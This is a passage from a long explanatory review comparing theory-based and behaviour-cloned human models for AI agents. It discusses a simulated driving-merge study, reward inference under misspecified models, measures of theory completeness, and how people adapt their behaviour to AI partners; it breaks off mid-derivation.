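where m is 1 if the robot merges in front of her and 0 if it doesn't. In recordings where the robot never merges, m is always 0. The data then determine a but contain no information about b, and every value of b fits equally well. After training, the network's predictions barely depended on the robot's plan, as if b were close to zero. In the theory-based model, b is negative even without data on merges, because a driver who wants to avoid a collision does best to brake.

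The usual remedy for a clone's compounding errors, collecting new data with the agent itself, failed here. The robot expected no reaction to merging, so it never tried to merge, and the new recordings contained no strong reactions that could have corrected this false expectation.

The network improved only when the researchers gave it recordings from a robot that already drove optimally, which a designer would not normally have. It then came close to the theory-based robot's reward, but it needed about ten times as much data and on average still let the human pass first. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no human model, needed several orders of magnitude more data and did far worse than either. That robot was also not given the physics of the cars, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a human model.

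The theory's success also depended on a good starting point. A person driving alone never has to avoid another car, so the first recordings contained no information about how much she cares about collisions. The model's weight on avoiding collisions happened to start above zero and stay there. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that, with a different starting weight and no recordings of the robot influencing the driver, the theory-based robot could have become stuck too. Part of what looks like extrapolation was therefore the researchers' own knowledge that drivers avoid collisions, which they had put into the model.

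### When the theory is wrong about the driver

In this first experiment, the "human" was a program that followed the theory exactly, with the same features and the same way of planning, so the result shows the value of a correct theory. To see what happens when the theory is wrong, Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated driver in eight ways.

| Simulated driver | How she departs from the theory |
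|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in her blind spots |
| Cautious | Swerves away as soon as the robot angles towards her lane |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Sensitive to direction | Minds a car beside her less than one in her own lane |
| Limited controls | Can steer and accelerate only half as hard |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car in her blind spot |
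| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

The researchers first trained both models on data from each modified driver and gave the network recordings of good robot driving where they could. The theory-based robot did better at first in every case. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

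This is surprising, because a flexible model should eventually beat one with false assumptions. But the robot planned only a few steps ahead, and the theory's mistakes happened to make up for this. For example, the theory wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front of her, which turned out to be worthwhile over the whole drive.

A wrong prediction can help. Suppose that merging leaves the robot worse off at first if the driver doesn't brake, but saves it time later.

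| Robot's plan | Next few steps, if she brakes | Next few steps, if she doesn't | Whole drive, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge in front | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The driver is aggressive and won't brake. A robot that predicts this correctly but looks only a few steps ahead expects 2 points from merging and 4 from waiting, so it waits and ends up with 9. If it wrongly predicts that she will brake, it expects 6 points from merging and 4 from waiting, so it merges and ends up with 12. A robot with the correct prediction and a longer view would also merge, because it would expect 12 points from merging and 9 from waiting. The false prediction helps only because it offsets the robot's short view. If merging earned only 5 points over the whole drive, perhaps because of a higher risk of collision, the same false prediction would leave the robot 4 points worse off.

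This experiment shows that improving one part of an agent can make the whole agent worse. A designer who replaces a crude human model with an accurate one should therefore retest the complete agent, and may need to improve the planner too. The experiment can't show that a wrong theory predicts better than a network.

Swamy and colleagues then ran a purer test of new situations by training both models on the original driver and pairing the robots with the modified drivers without further training. The theory-based model tended to transfer better. The short-sighted, limited and panicking drivers all go more slowly, which makes merging even more worthwhile than with the original driver, and the theory-based model still predicted that a merge would work. The network predicted poorly because its inputs no longer resembled its training data. The theory-based model also did better with the aggressive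 driver and the one with an obstructed view. With the cautious driver and the one who protects her blind spots, both robots did about as well as before.

Here too, the theory's success was partly luck. It favoured merging, and most of the changes to the drivers either made merging safer or made little difference. In a scene where slow drivers made merging a bad idea, the same persistence could have led to worse results. Most of the modified drivers also still chose their actions by maximising some reward, as the theory assumes. Real drivers may depart from that assumption in ways that nobody thought to simulate. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network would usually outperform the theory eventually if it had enough of the right data.

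The right data may be easier to get than the experiment suggests. Drivers in ordinary traffic constantly merge in front of others and make them slow down, so recordings of that traffic would include the reaction missing from this small network's training data. Swamy and colleagues suggest using such data. Cornelisse and colleagues later trained driving models on data from real drivers, but their tests with replayed vehicles can't show whether a model has learned how an agent influences people.

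### When each kind extrapolates

A theory can predict behavior in a new situation if its formula includes what changed. Expected utility theory can take any prizes and probabilities as inputs, and the driving model can take any plan the robot might make. A theory can't predict the effect of a change its formula leaves out, such as rewording a game while keeping the payoffs the same. Its parameters also have to mean the same thing in the old and new situations, and Blanco and colleagues' results suggest that the weights people put on inequality often don't.

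Some of those parameters may have no support in the data, like the weight on avoiding collisions for a driver who was alone on the road. The theory will still produce a prediction, but it can be no better than the starting assumption. That is useful when the assumption is common knowledge about people, but a guess could be mistaken for a measurement. Refitting the driving model's weights from several starting values would reveal the problem. If the resulting weights are far apart but fit the recordings equally well, the data don't determine their values.

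A learned model can cope well with new people when the situations stay the same, as the 30-country comparison shows. It can also cope with new situations that fall within the range of those it trained on, much as Jha and colleagues' agent, which was trained without human data, coped with unfamiliar kitchens. It is weak when the new situation changes a feature that never varied in training. More of the same data doesn't help, because a million recordings of a robot that never merges contain no more information about merging than a hundred do. If the feature that never varied is the agent's own behaviour, someone has to vary it on purpose or find recordings of people who behave as the agent will.

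Combined models can use theory where recordings are scarce and data where recordings are plentiful, which Swamy and colleagues also recommend. The language-model experiment is the best evidence here that this can work with unfamiliar rules, but it covers only a person's first choice in a game, and nobody had to act on the predictions.

Designers can test for this by holding out whole situations. With recordings of ten tasks, they would fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this for each task. Splitting all the recordings at random puts every task in both halves, so a model can score well by memorising them. The worst of the ten results deserves as much attention as the average, because the random forest did fine in most pairs of groups but failed badly in a few. The test can't detect problems caused by something that was the same in all ten tasks but differs in the agent's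 next one. For those, the designer has to judge the model's assumptions directly.

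## What each kind of model lets people inspect and understand

Designers have to find a human model's assumptions before they can judge them. They can read the assumptions in Fehr and Schmidt's formula directly, while those of a cloned network are spread over thousands of weights. People often call the theory interpretable for this reason. The word covers three separate abilities: reading what a model assumes about people, predicting where it will fail, and correcting it.

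If a designer fits α = 1 to the responders in the ten-dollar negotiation, the model predicts that a responder who is behind would pay $1 to cost the other player $2. The designer can check that prediction against common sense, or compare α with the average of 0.53 in published studies. The designer can also use the formula to work out which behaviour the model rules out. Accepting $6 out of $10 is worth at least 4 to any responder whose β is between 0 and 1, so a partner who keeps refusing such offers doesn't fit the model. If the agent's next task is a different kind of game, the designer can replace α with the published average for that kind, without new recordings.

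A distribution of levels is just as easy to use. A cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 implies that 22 per cent of people don't think about the agent at all. If the users are likely to be tired or distracted, the designer can raise that share and see whether the agent's plan still works.

A single weight in a cloned network has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on all the other weights. The designer can still test the network by changing one feature of a situation and seeing how the prediction changes. In Swamy and colleagues' driving study, this kind of test exposes a fault directly, because changing only the robot's plan barely changed the network's prediction of the other driver. But such tests find faults only in situations that somebody thinks to try. Fixing those faults usually requires new recordings and retraining, which may make correct predictions wrong.

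### Whether the parameters mean what they say

A readable number can still be misleading. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to people's first choices in 466 matrix games. The estimated average level was 0.5, which puts 61 per cent of people at level 0. Adding logit noise to the model raised the average to 1.4, which puts only 25 per cent at level 0.

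The people and their choices were the same in both cases. Without noise, players above level 0 never make mistakes, so the model can explain an unexpected choice only by placing the player at level 0. Adding noise allows deeper thinkers to make such choices too. A third model, which puts everybody at level 1 and adds noise, predicted the choices almost as well as the noisy hierarchy. The data therefore don't show how deeply people reason, and a designer who treats τ as a measure of a partner's depth of reasoning could be badly wrong.

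The inequity aversion model has a similar weakness. Blanco and colleagues found that α and β often predicted how many people would make a given choice but not which people.

### One set of choices, several explanations

Even a model that fits one person perfectly may be wrong about what she wants. Suppose a proposer with $10 can offer either $5 or $2, and offers $5 about 92 per cent of the time. (λ is again the logit parameter, so a higher λ means more precise choices.)

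She may be fair-minded. If β = 0.6 and she expects responders to accept either offer, the even split is worth 5 to her and keeping $8 is worth 8 − 0.6 · 6 = 4.4. With λ = 4, she offers $5 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4 · 0.6)) = 0.92.

Or she may be selfish and afraid of rejection. If she thinks responders accept $2 only a quarter of the time, that offer is worth 0.25 · 8 = 2 to her, while the even split is worth 5. With λ = 0.8, the probability that she offers the even split is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8 · 3)), which is also 0.92.

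| Chance of an even split | Fair-minded and precise | Selfish, careless and afraid of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Responder can refuse | 92% | 92% |
| Responder can't refuse | 92% | 8% |

More games of the first kind will never show whether she is fair-minded or selfish. But an agent that lets her divide $10 and cannot refuse her offer will receive an average of $4.75 if she is fair-minded and $2.25 if she is selfish.

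Taking away the right to refuse shows which of the two she is, but another ambiguity remains. Someone who then splits evenly 8 per cent of the time may be selfish and error-prone (β = 0, λ = 0.8), or may care moderately about fairness and choose precisely (β = 0.4, λ = 4). The designer can tell these apart by raising the even split from $5 each to $6 each, which makes fairness cheaper. The selfish person then splits evenly 17 per cent of the time, and the person who cares about fairness 83 per cent. Such tests work only if β and λ stay the same from one choice to the next, which the designer has to assume.

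In tasks with many steps, recorded choices can't fully determine a person's rewards, however varied the choices are. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that many different sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, even if the person follows logit choice exactly. For example, a cook who gains 5 points of pleasure from picking up an onion and loses 5 on putting it down behaves just like one who doesn't care about onions, if every onion gets put down and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

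### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

The problem becomes much worse if the designer doesn't assume any particular way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Even if an agent knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with that knowledge, because some planner, however strange, would turn it into exactly her behaviour.

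The natural defence is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and show that some absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- Her only desire is to do whatever she in fact does, and she always succeeds.
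- She hates doing whatever she does, and always picks the worst action.

An explanation of someone's behavior combines what she wants with how well she plans, and reversing both makes the explanation only slightly longer. Suppose a cook makes soup because she wants it and plans well. The explanation that she hates soup and plans as badly as possible is about as simple and fits the same actions. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to stop her cooking.

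Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They point out that an account of human biases needs a lot of detail, and that people have long failed to find a simple one. A critic can answer that any program that reproduces human behaviour must be long, and that the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to do it. Their reasoning would also count against physics, where "events happen as they do" is an alternative to real laws. This is a good objection to the claim about length, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is still about as short as the sensible one.

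All these explanations predict the same actions, so an agent that only has to predict behaviour it has already learned can ignore the differences between them. Those differences matter when the agent tries to help a person get what she wants, or to do better than she does.

The agent then needs assumptions that don't come from observing her. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding a few, and note that people must already share some, since they often agree about one another's motives. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people whose biases the agent had to learn. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to optimal or that the agent knows her goals in some of the tasks.

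Learning how the person plans gave better estimates of her goals than assuming the wrong biases. But the agent represented her planning with a neural network, whose approximation errors reduced the accuracy of the estimates far more than learning improved it. Shah and colleagues conclude that agents need an approach between learning flexibly and assuming known human biases, much like the combined models that researchers use for prediction.

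### How far a wrong assumption distorts the goal

The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a better one further away. An agent that assumes logit choice concludes that she values the two rewards about equally. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

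An agent can also misjudge which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what she wants. Some of these mistakes do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had may be able to choose the safer assumption.

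Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong inference about their goal. For tasks with continuous actions, and for any error however small, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that error in every situation, but whose inferred goal is very far from the true one. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, because the constructed person acts oddly at exactly the actions that were recorded.

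Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) · D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, and c is a positive constant that depends on the task and the model. If c = 1 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving D halves this limit. Roughly, the condition requires that once a higher reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails in some simple navigation tasks, but in their simulations of short-sighted, overconfident and inexperienced people, small modelling errors still led to small errors in the inferred goal.

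Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a moon-landing game, in which the agent had to infer where the player was trying to land. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the agent's model of the player from near-perfect play towards a clone of the recorded play, the agent estimated the landing place more accurately. The clone also stood in for the real players in this test, so the agent's model could match the player exactly, which a designer can't normally expect.

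### What a good fit is worth

A theory can fit the data well because it is right or because it could have fitted almost anything. Two measures help to tell these cases apart. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, defined *completeness*, the share of predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error).

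Their later work on flexible theories applies this measure to people's values for 25 lotteries. The naive rule, that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory reduced this to 63.75. The lowest error, 61.87, came from a table that predicts the average answer for each lottery. This remaining error is mostly disagreement among people that can't be predicted from the lottery's description. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87), or 95 per cent.

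*Restrictiveness* measures how much behaviour a theory rules out. Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of answers that obeyed only basic rules, such as never valuing a better lottery below a worse one. They fitted prospect theory to each set and divided its error by the naive rule's error. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is 0 for a theory that can fit everything and 1 for one that fits random data no better than the naive rule. Prospect theory scored 0.29, so it removed about 71 per cent of the naive rule's error even on random answers.

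| Model | Task | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lotteries | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory | Lotteries | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, distorted probabilities only | Lotteries | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Matrix games | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Level-1 with noise | Matrix games | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | Matrix games | 0.73 | 0.82 |

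Level-1 with noise comes out best for the games because it predicts about as well as the noisy hierarchy while ruling out more behaviour. Prospect theory's near-perfect fit is weaker evidence for its account of people, since it would have fitted many other kinds of behaviour fairly well too. A large enough cloned network could fit almost any of the invented data sets, so its good fit is even weaker evidence for an explanation of why people act as they do, however useful its predictions are. A restrictive theory also lets the designer notice problems sooner, because unexpected behaviour produces large errors instead of a slightly different parameter.

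Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, objects that restrictiveness treats every parameter value as equally acceptable, whereas economists believe that some values are more plausible than others. She took the parameters from earlier studies instead of fitting them to the lottery data. With these borrowed values, expected utility kept 85 per cent of its fitted completeness and prospect theory 66 per cent, but disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike a result worse than they expected, kept only 3 per cent. Although the parameters of all three theories are easy to interpret, a designer without data on new users would gain almost nothing by borrowing published values for disappointment aversion, but could reasonably do so for expected utility and prospect theory, at least for lotteries like these.

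### Networks that help to improve theories

Learned models can also show researchers what a theory is missing. The economist Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg (2019) looked at games in which a learning algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and the level-1 model didn't. People in these games seemed to avoid risk. Suppose one action pays 0 or 10 and another pays 4 or 5, depending on what the other player does. A level-1 player, who expects the other player to choose at random, picks the first action because it averages 5 against 4.5. If she values money by its square root, the averages become 1.58 and 2.12, and she picks the second. Adding risk aversion to the level-1 model made it as accurate as the algorithm, and the new model also worked well in other games.

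Fudenberg and Liang also trained an algorithm to predict where the level-1 model would fail, used it to pick new games, and collected people's choices in them. The level-1 model failed in those games, and another theory explained the choices better. An agent's designer could use the same method to search for dangerous situations before the agent interacts with people.

This approach has also worked for repeated play. In a study that Liang reviews, Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022) found that a leading theory of how players learn was only about 30 per cent complete. They checked which inputs mattered most to more accurate algorithms and found that players sorted the possible actions into two groups and tended not to repeat choices from the same group. A theory that included this habit matched the best algorithm.

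Other researchers give the network a readable structure from the start. Peterson and colleagues (2021), whose work Liang also reviews, kept the formula of prospect theory but let a network learn how people value money and how they distort probabilities. Anyone can plot the two learned functions as curves, and the model predicted choices better than the standard versions of the theory.

The parts of a network may not do what their labels suggest. GameNet, the network that Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown trained on matrix games, has separate parts for level-0 behaviour and strategic reasoning. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proves that the level-0 part can reason strategically by itself. It can predict that the other player will go for her largest payoff, and respond to that.

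ElementaryNet cannot reason strategically, by design. It combines four small networks, each of which receives only one number for every outcome of the game: the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, their sum or their difference. A network that receives only the sum, for instance, gets the same input for an outcome that pays 8 and 2 as for one that pays 2 and 8. Strategic reasoning requires using the other player's payoffs to predict her choice and then the player's own payoffs to respond, and no single number provides both.

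d'Eon and colleagues tested the models on 26,553 choices in 366 games. By itself, ElementaryNet predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters. Once they added one level of strategic reasoning, it did about as well as GameNet. The strict separation therefore cost no measurable accuracy, and the level-0 part is now truly non-strategic. But the four networks are still opaque inside, so a designer can tell what kind of reasoning they leave out without knowing exactly what they have learned.

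None of this work tested whether a more readable model leads to a better or safer partner. The studies of agents in kitchens, Minecraft, Hanabi and simulated traffic compared human models by how well the agents performed. They didn't compare designers who could inspect the model with designers who couldn't. The closest examples are repairs made after watching a model act. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, saw their clones walking into each other and made them move at random after getting stuck.

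Correcting an error found through inspection could also make an agent worse. If a designer had corrected the false prediction about Swamy and colleagues' aggressive driver but kept the robot's short planning horizon, the robot would not have made a merge that paid off.

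## What happens when people adapt to the agent

Researchers usually fit a human model to behaviour from before the agent existed. As people work with the agent, they learn its habits and change their own. A behaviour-cloned model can't predict this change because it is a fixed rule fitted to their earlier behaviour. Predicting it requires a theory-based model whose parameters stay the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

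Suppose a person and an agent share a workbench. After each job, the person decides whether to clean it, and the agent then decides whether to clean up any mess she leaves. A clean bench is worth 10 points to each of them, and whoever cleans it loses 4. In recordings of two people, the second person cleans up half of the messes the first leaves. For the first person, cleaning is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and leaving the mess is worth 0.5 · 10 = 5. Logit choice with λ = 1 predicts that she cleans 73 per cent of the time, and a clone trained on the recordings predicts the same.

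Under either model, the agent does best by cleaning up every mess she leaves, which earns it 6 points each time instead of 0. But once she notices that the agent always cleans up, leaving a mess is worth 10 points to her, and she hardly cleans anymore.

| Agent's habit when she leaves a mess | Both models' prediction that she cleans | How often she cleans once she knows the habit | Agent's predicted average | Agent's real average |
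|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cleans it up | 73% | 2% | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Cleans it up half the time | 73% | 73% | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Refitting the models to her new behaviour helps only until the agent changes again. The refitted clone predicts 2 per cent. The theory can also predict 2 per cent, but if the designer still assumes that she expects the agent to clean up half of her messes, her penalty for cleaning has to rise from 4 points to 9. If the agent then goes back to cleaning up half the time, she returns to 73 per cent and both models are wrong again. A theory that treats her expectation of the agent as a separate input predicts every case correctly with the original penalty of 4.

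The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about governments in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were using equations estimated from past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations. Firms respond differently to an investment tax credit, for example, depending on whether they expect it to last. The usual remedy is to model what a policy should not change, such as people's tastes, and to derive their behaviour from those tastes and their expectations.

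This *Lucas critique* counts against clones and against any theory whose parameters reflect people's expectations about their partner. It favours a theory of motives only if those motives stay the same when the partner is a machine.

### Which parameters move

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and sums of $1 to $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis' summary, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Proposals came from other people or an AI, and the researchers told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer.

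People whose responses to offers trained an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they stood to benefit. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments in which these people accepted fewer unfair offers, and so gave up money, even when they would never meet the AI they were training. In a later study, participants could return for another session in which their answers no longer trained an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their new behaviour.

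In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much a person dislikes getting less than the other player. If a responder raises her lowest acceptable offer from $2.50 to $3.33 out of $10 to teach the AI, her α appears to double from 0.5 to 1. A clone fitted to her choices will copy her refusals. Either model may then be wrong about users who aren't trying to teach the agent anything. It's also unclear why people changed. Kool suggests the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the AI's future.

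People can also change how deeply they reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent.

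The students seem to have changed their guesses because they expected more of the machines, and probably not because they had become better at reasoning between the two tasks. A level-k model would still count the change as deeper reasoning. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the language models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize. A person's measured level therefore depends partly on what she believes about her partner, and a level measured in play against people may not apply when she plays with an AI.

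The students were wrong about these particular models, since both models had guessed 50. The mistake did not hurt their results, because any guess below 50 would have won. The size of the change is also uncertain. Everyone played against people first, so some of the drop may come from thinking about the game longer. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses is no longer significant (p = 0.153), and the rise in zeros is only suggestive (p = 0.066). The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and people may expect something different from today's models.

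People may also treat a cooperative machine less generously than a cooperative person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Participants expected an AI partner to be about as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated less with it. Since their expectations were similar, the difference was probably in β, the dislike of being ahead. A model fitted to games between people would overestimate how often users return an agent's favours.

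In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) studied a cleaning game much like the workbench example. A person and an agent share a grid with five pieces of dirt. A player loses 5 points for moving and 1 for standing still, and both players receive 100 points once all the dirt is gone. The researchers counted how often people stood still.

| What the agent does | Times the person stood still per game |
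|---|---|
| Never helps | 9.1 |
| Maximises its own reward against a clone | 8.8 |
| Moves at random | 4.9 |
| Always goes to the nearest dirt | 3.1 |
| Plans an efficient route through the dirt | 2.6 |
| Takes the farthest dirt it can reach first | 2.3 |
| Gives weight to the person's reward as well | 1.2 |

Shapira and Azaria suspect that some people stood still next to the hard-working agents because they realised the agent would finish without them. This free-riding was mild. People stood still far more often with agents that refused to help, perhaps in revenge or in the hope that the agent would give in. Games with an unhelpful partner may also have lasted longer, giving people more time to stand still. To capture how people react to unhelpful agents, a model needs a weight on reciprocity, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula lacks. Each person played only once, so people can react to an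 agent's habits within a single short game.

People can also make up for a poor agent's weaknesses by adapting to it. Carroll and colleagues suspected this had happened when people played Overcooked with their rigid self-play agent. As at the workbench, the person's expectation of the agent changes, but here the two cooks share one score, so what she learns helps them both. If Carroll and colleagues are right, tests with a fixed proxy exaggerate the difference between good and bad agents. A single short game with a real person may do the same, because she has had little time to learn.

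### Human models that include adaptation

One way to address the Lucas critique is to include the person's reaction to the agent in the model. Gal and Pfeffer (2007), in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, did this for repeated rounds of Colored Trails, the trading game used in the earlier negotiation studies. The two players took turns as proposer and responder.

The model gives each player a *merit* score, which starts at zero and records how kindly that player has treated the other. After each round it changes by

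(partner's gain from the deal − partner's gain from a fair deal) / (partner's largest possible gain − partner's smallest possible gain).

The fair deal is the one that maximises the product of the two players' gains. If the partner's possible gains run from 0 to 100 and the fair deal would give the partner 40 points, a player's merit rises by 0.2 when they propose a deal that gives the partner 60.

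A player's utility is a weighted sum of her own gain, her partner's gain and two terms for reciprocity. The backward-looking term multiplies the partner's gain by the partner's merit, so she benefits from rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness. The forward-looking term is what she expects to earn in later rounds because of how she treats her partner now. Gal and Pfeffer learned the weights from 287 games among ten people.

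| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Real offer among the model's top quarter | Responses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from one-shot games | 27.2 | 42% | 68% |
| No reciprocity | 26.5 | 46% | 66% |
| Backward-looking only | 24.3 | 42% | 72% |
| Forward-looking only | 24.3 | 51% | 70% |
| Both | 24.4 | 50% | 66% |

The weights from one-shot games had the largest prediction error, as expected from the Lucas critique, because people have more reasons to be kind when they will meet again. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that looking forward matters more than looking back. But with ten people, the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance, and the researchers didn't build an agent from the model. The forward-looking term could explain why a responder would turn down money to train an AI that will make her offers later, but not why people did so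 for an AI they would never meet.

In physical tasks, either the person or the robot often has to give way. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues developed the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model for this problem. In the model, a person remembers only the last few moves, and when her way of doing the task conflicts with the robot's, she switches to the robot's way with some probability. The robot estimates this probability, called her *adaptability*, by insisting on the better way for a while and watching how she reacts.

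Suppose people are equally likely to have an adaptability of 0.5 or 0.1. The first kind of person refuses to switch three times in a row 12.5 per cent of the time, and the second kind 72.9 per cent of the time. Someone who refuses three times in a row therefore has an 85 per cent chance of being the less adaptable kind. The robot can then do the task her way, because continuing to insist would waste time and might lose her trust.

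*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists two studies by Nikolaidis and colleagues: a 2016 study with 69 participants, in which a person and a robot carried a table together, and a 2017 study with 170 participants. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that teams performed better when the robot modeled the person's adaptability than when it simply adapted to the person, and that people's trust in the robot did not suffer. The model assumes that a person's adaptability stays fixed, but someone who gives way at first because the robot is new to her may become more stubborn once she knows the task.

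Other models describe what the person believes the agent is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. If the agent expects the person to take the nearest tool regardless of what the agent does, it will make a long trip for the other one. If the person watches the agent and adjusts, the agent can go for the tool that works best for the team and leave the other to her.

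The model combines a clone with level-k reasoning. Level 0 is a network that copies how people walk to a given goal. A level-1 person believes that the agent moves like level 0, and she infers its goal from its steps:

P(goal | steps) ∝ P(goal) · Π P(step | position, goal).

Suppose a human partner thinks that people heading for the star step right 80 per cent of the time, and people heading for the triangle 40 per cent of the time. If she sees the agent step right once, her estimate of the chance that it is heading for the star rises from one half to two thirds. A second step to the right raises it to four fifths. An agent trained with this model can choose its early steps to show where it is going.

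Yu and colleagues tested the agent with 400 people on a small grid, where both players had to reach the same type of goal without colliding. It did significantly better than an agent trained on the clone alone (p < 0.0001), and also beat agents trained with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and the Maximum Entropy Population. The clone-trained agent did not differ significantly from the Fictitious Co-Play agent. These results are strong evidence that modelling a person's reaction to an agent can make the agent a better teammate, at least in a simple task where the players must guess each other's goals.

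The belief-based agent's advantage depends on people paying attention to what it does. With simulated partners who inferred the agent's goal, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the clone-trained agent. With partners who ignored the agent, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.63. Its model of people also assumes that the way they form beliefs doesn't change. After many games, a person may realise that the agent doesn't move like a human and start to interpret its steps differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume both behaviour and beliefs stay stable over time.

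Language models used as simulated partners may not adapt as people do, even though they can read the whole history of a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family. In the main game, four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common pot, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each player. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size.

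The largest model could react to others. When Teo told it the other players' average contribution, it contributed about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, close to the usual range for people who cooperate if others do. But when it played round by round, its contributions didn't decline as people's do, and it usually kept contributing even when the instructions identified the last round. Teo concludes that the models use a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and don't change it, whereas people revise theirs.

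An agent that trains with such a stand-in could learn that nobody ever takes advantage of its generosity. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, however, and Teo cites a study in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round. Those larger models could be poor stand-ins for a different reason, since people's contributions typically drop only partly at the end.

### Giving weight to the person's reward

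Shapira and Azaria take a simpler approach than modelling how people adapt. Their agent, SARL, is selfish in the sense that the designers want it to earn as much as possible for itself. But it plans as if it also cared about the person, and maximises

β · (agent's reward) + (1 − β) · (person's reward).

This β is the weight on the agent's own reward and is unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's β. The reasoning is that a person who departs from the human model usually does so to earn more herself. If the agent's plan is also good for her, such departures are less likely to ruin it. She may also cooperate more with an agent that treats her well.

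To choose β, the designer needs two numbers. The first, µ, is the accuracy of the human model, meaning the share of single moves it predicts correctly. The second, ρ, is the correlation between the agent's and the person's total scores in recorded games, which shows how closely their interests agree. Let H be the highest return the agent could expect and L a low one. Shapira and Azaria assume that pursuing the person's reward takes the agent a fraction ρ of the way from L to H. Pursuing its own reward takes it a fraction µ of the way, but the model becomes less reliable as the agent plans more selfishly, so they multiply µ by 1 − β/2. The agent's expected return is then

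v = L + (H − L) · [β(1 − β/2)µ + (1 − β)ρ].

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives (1 − β)µ − ρ = 0, and therefore

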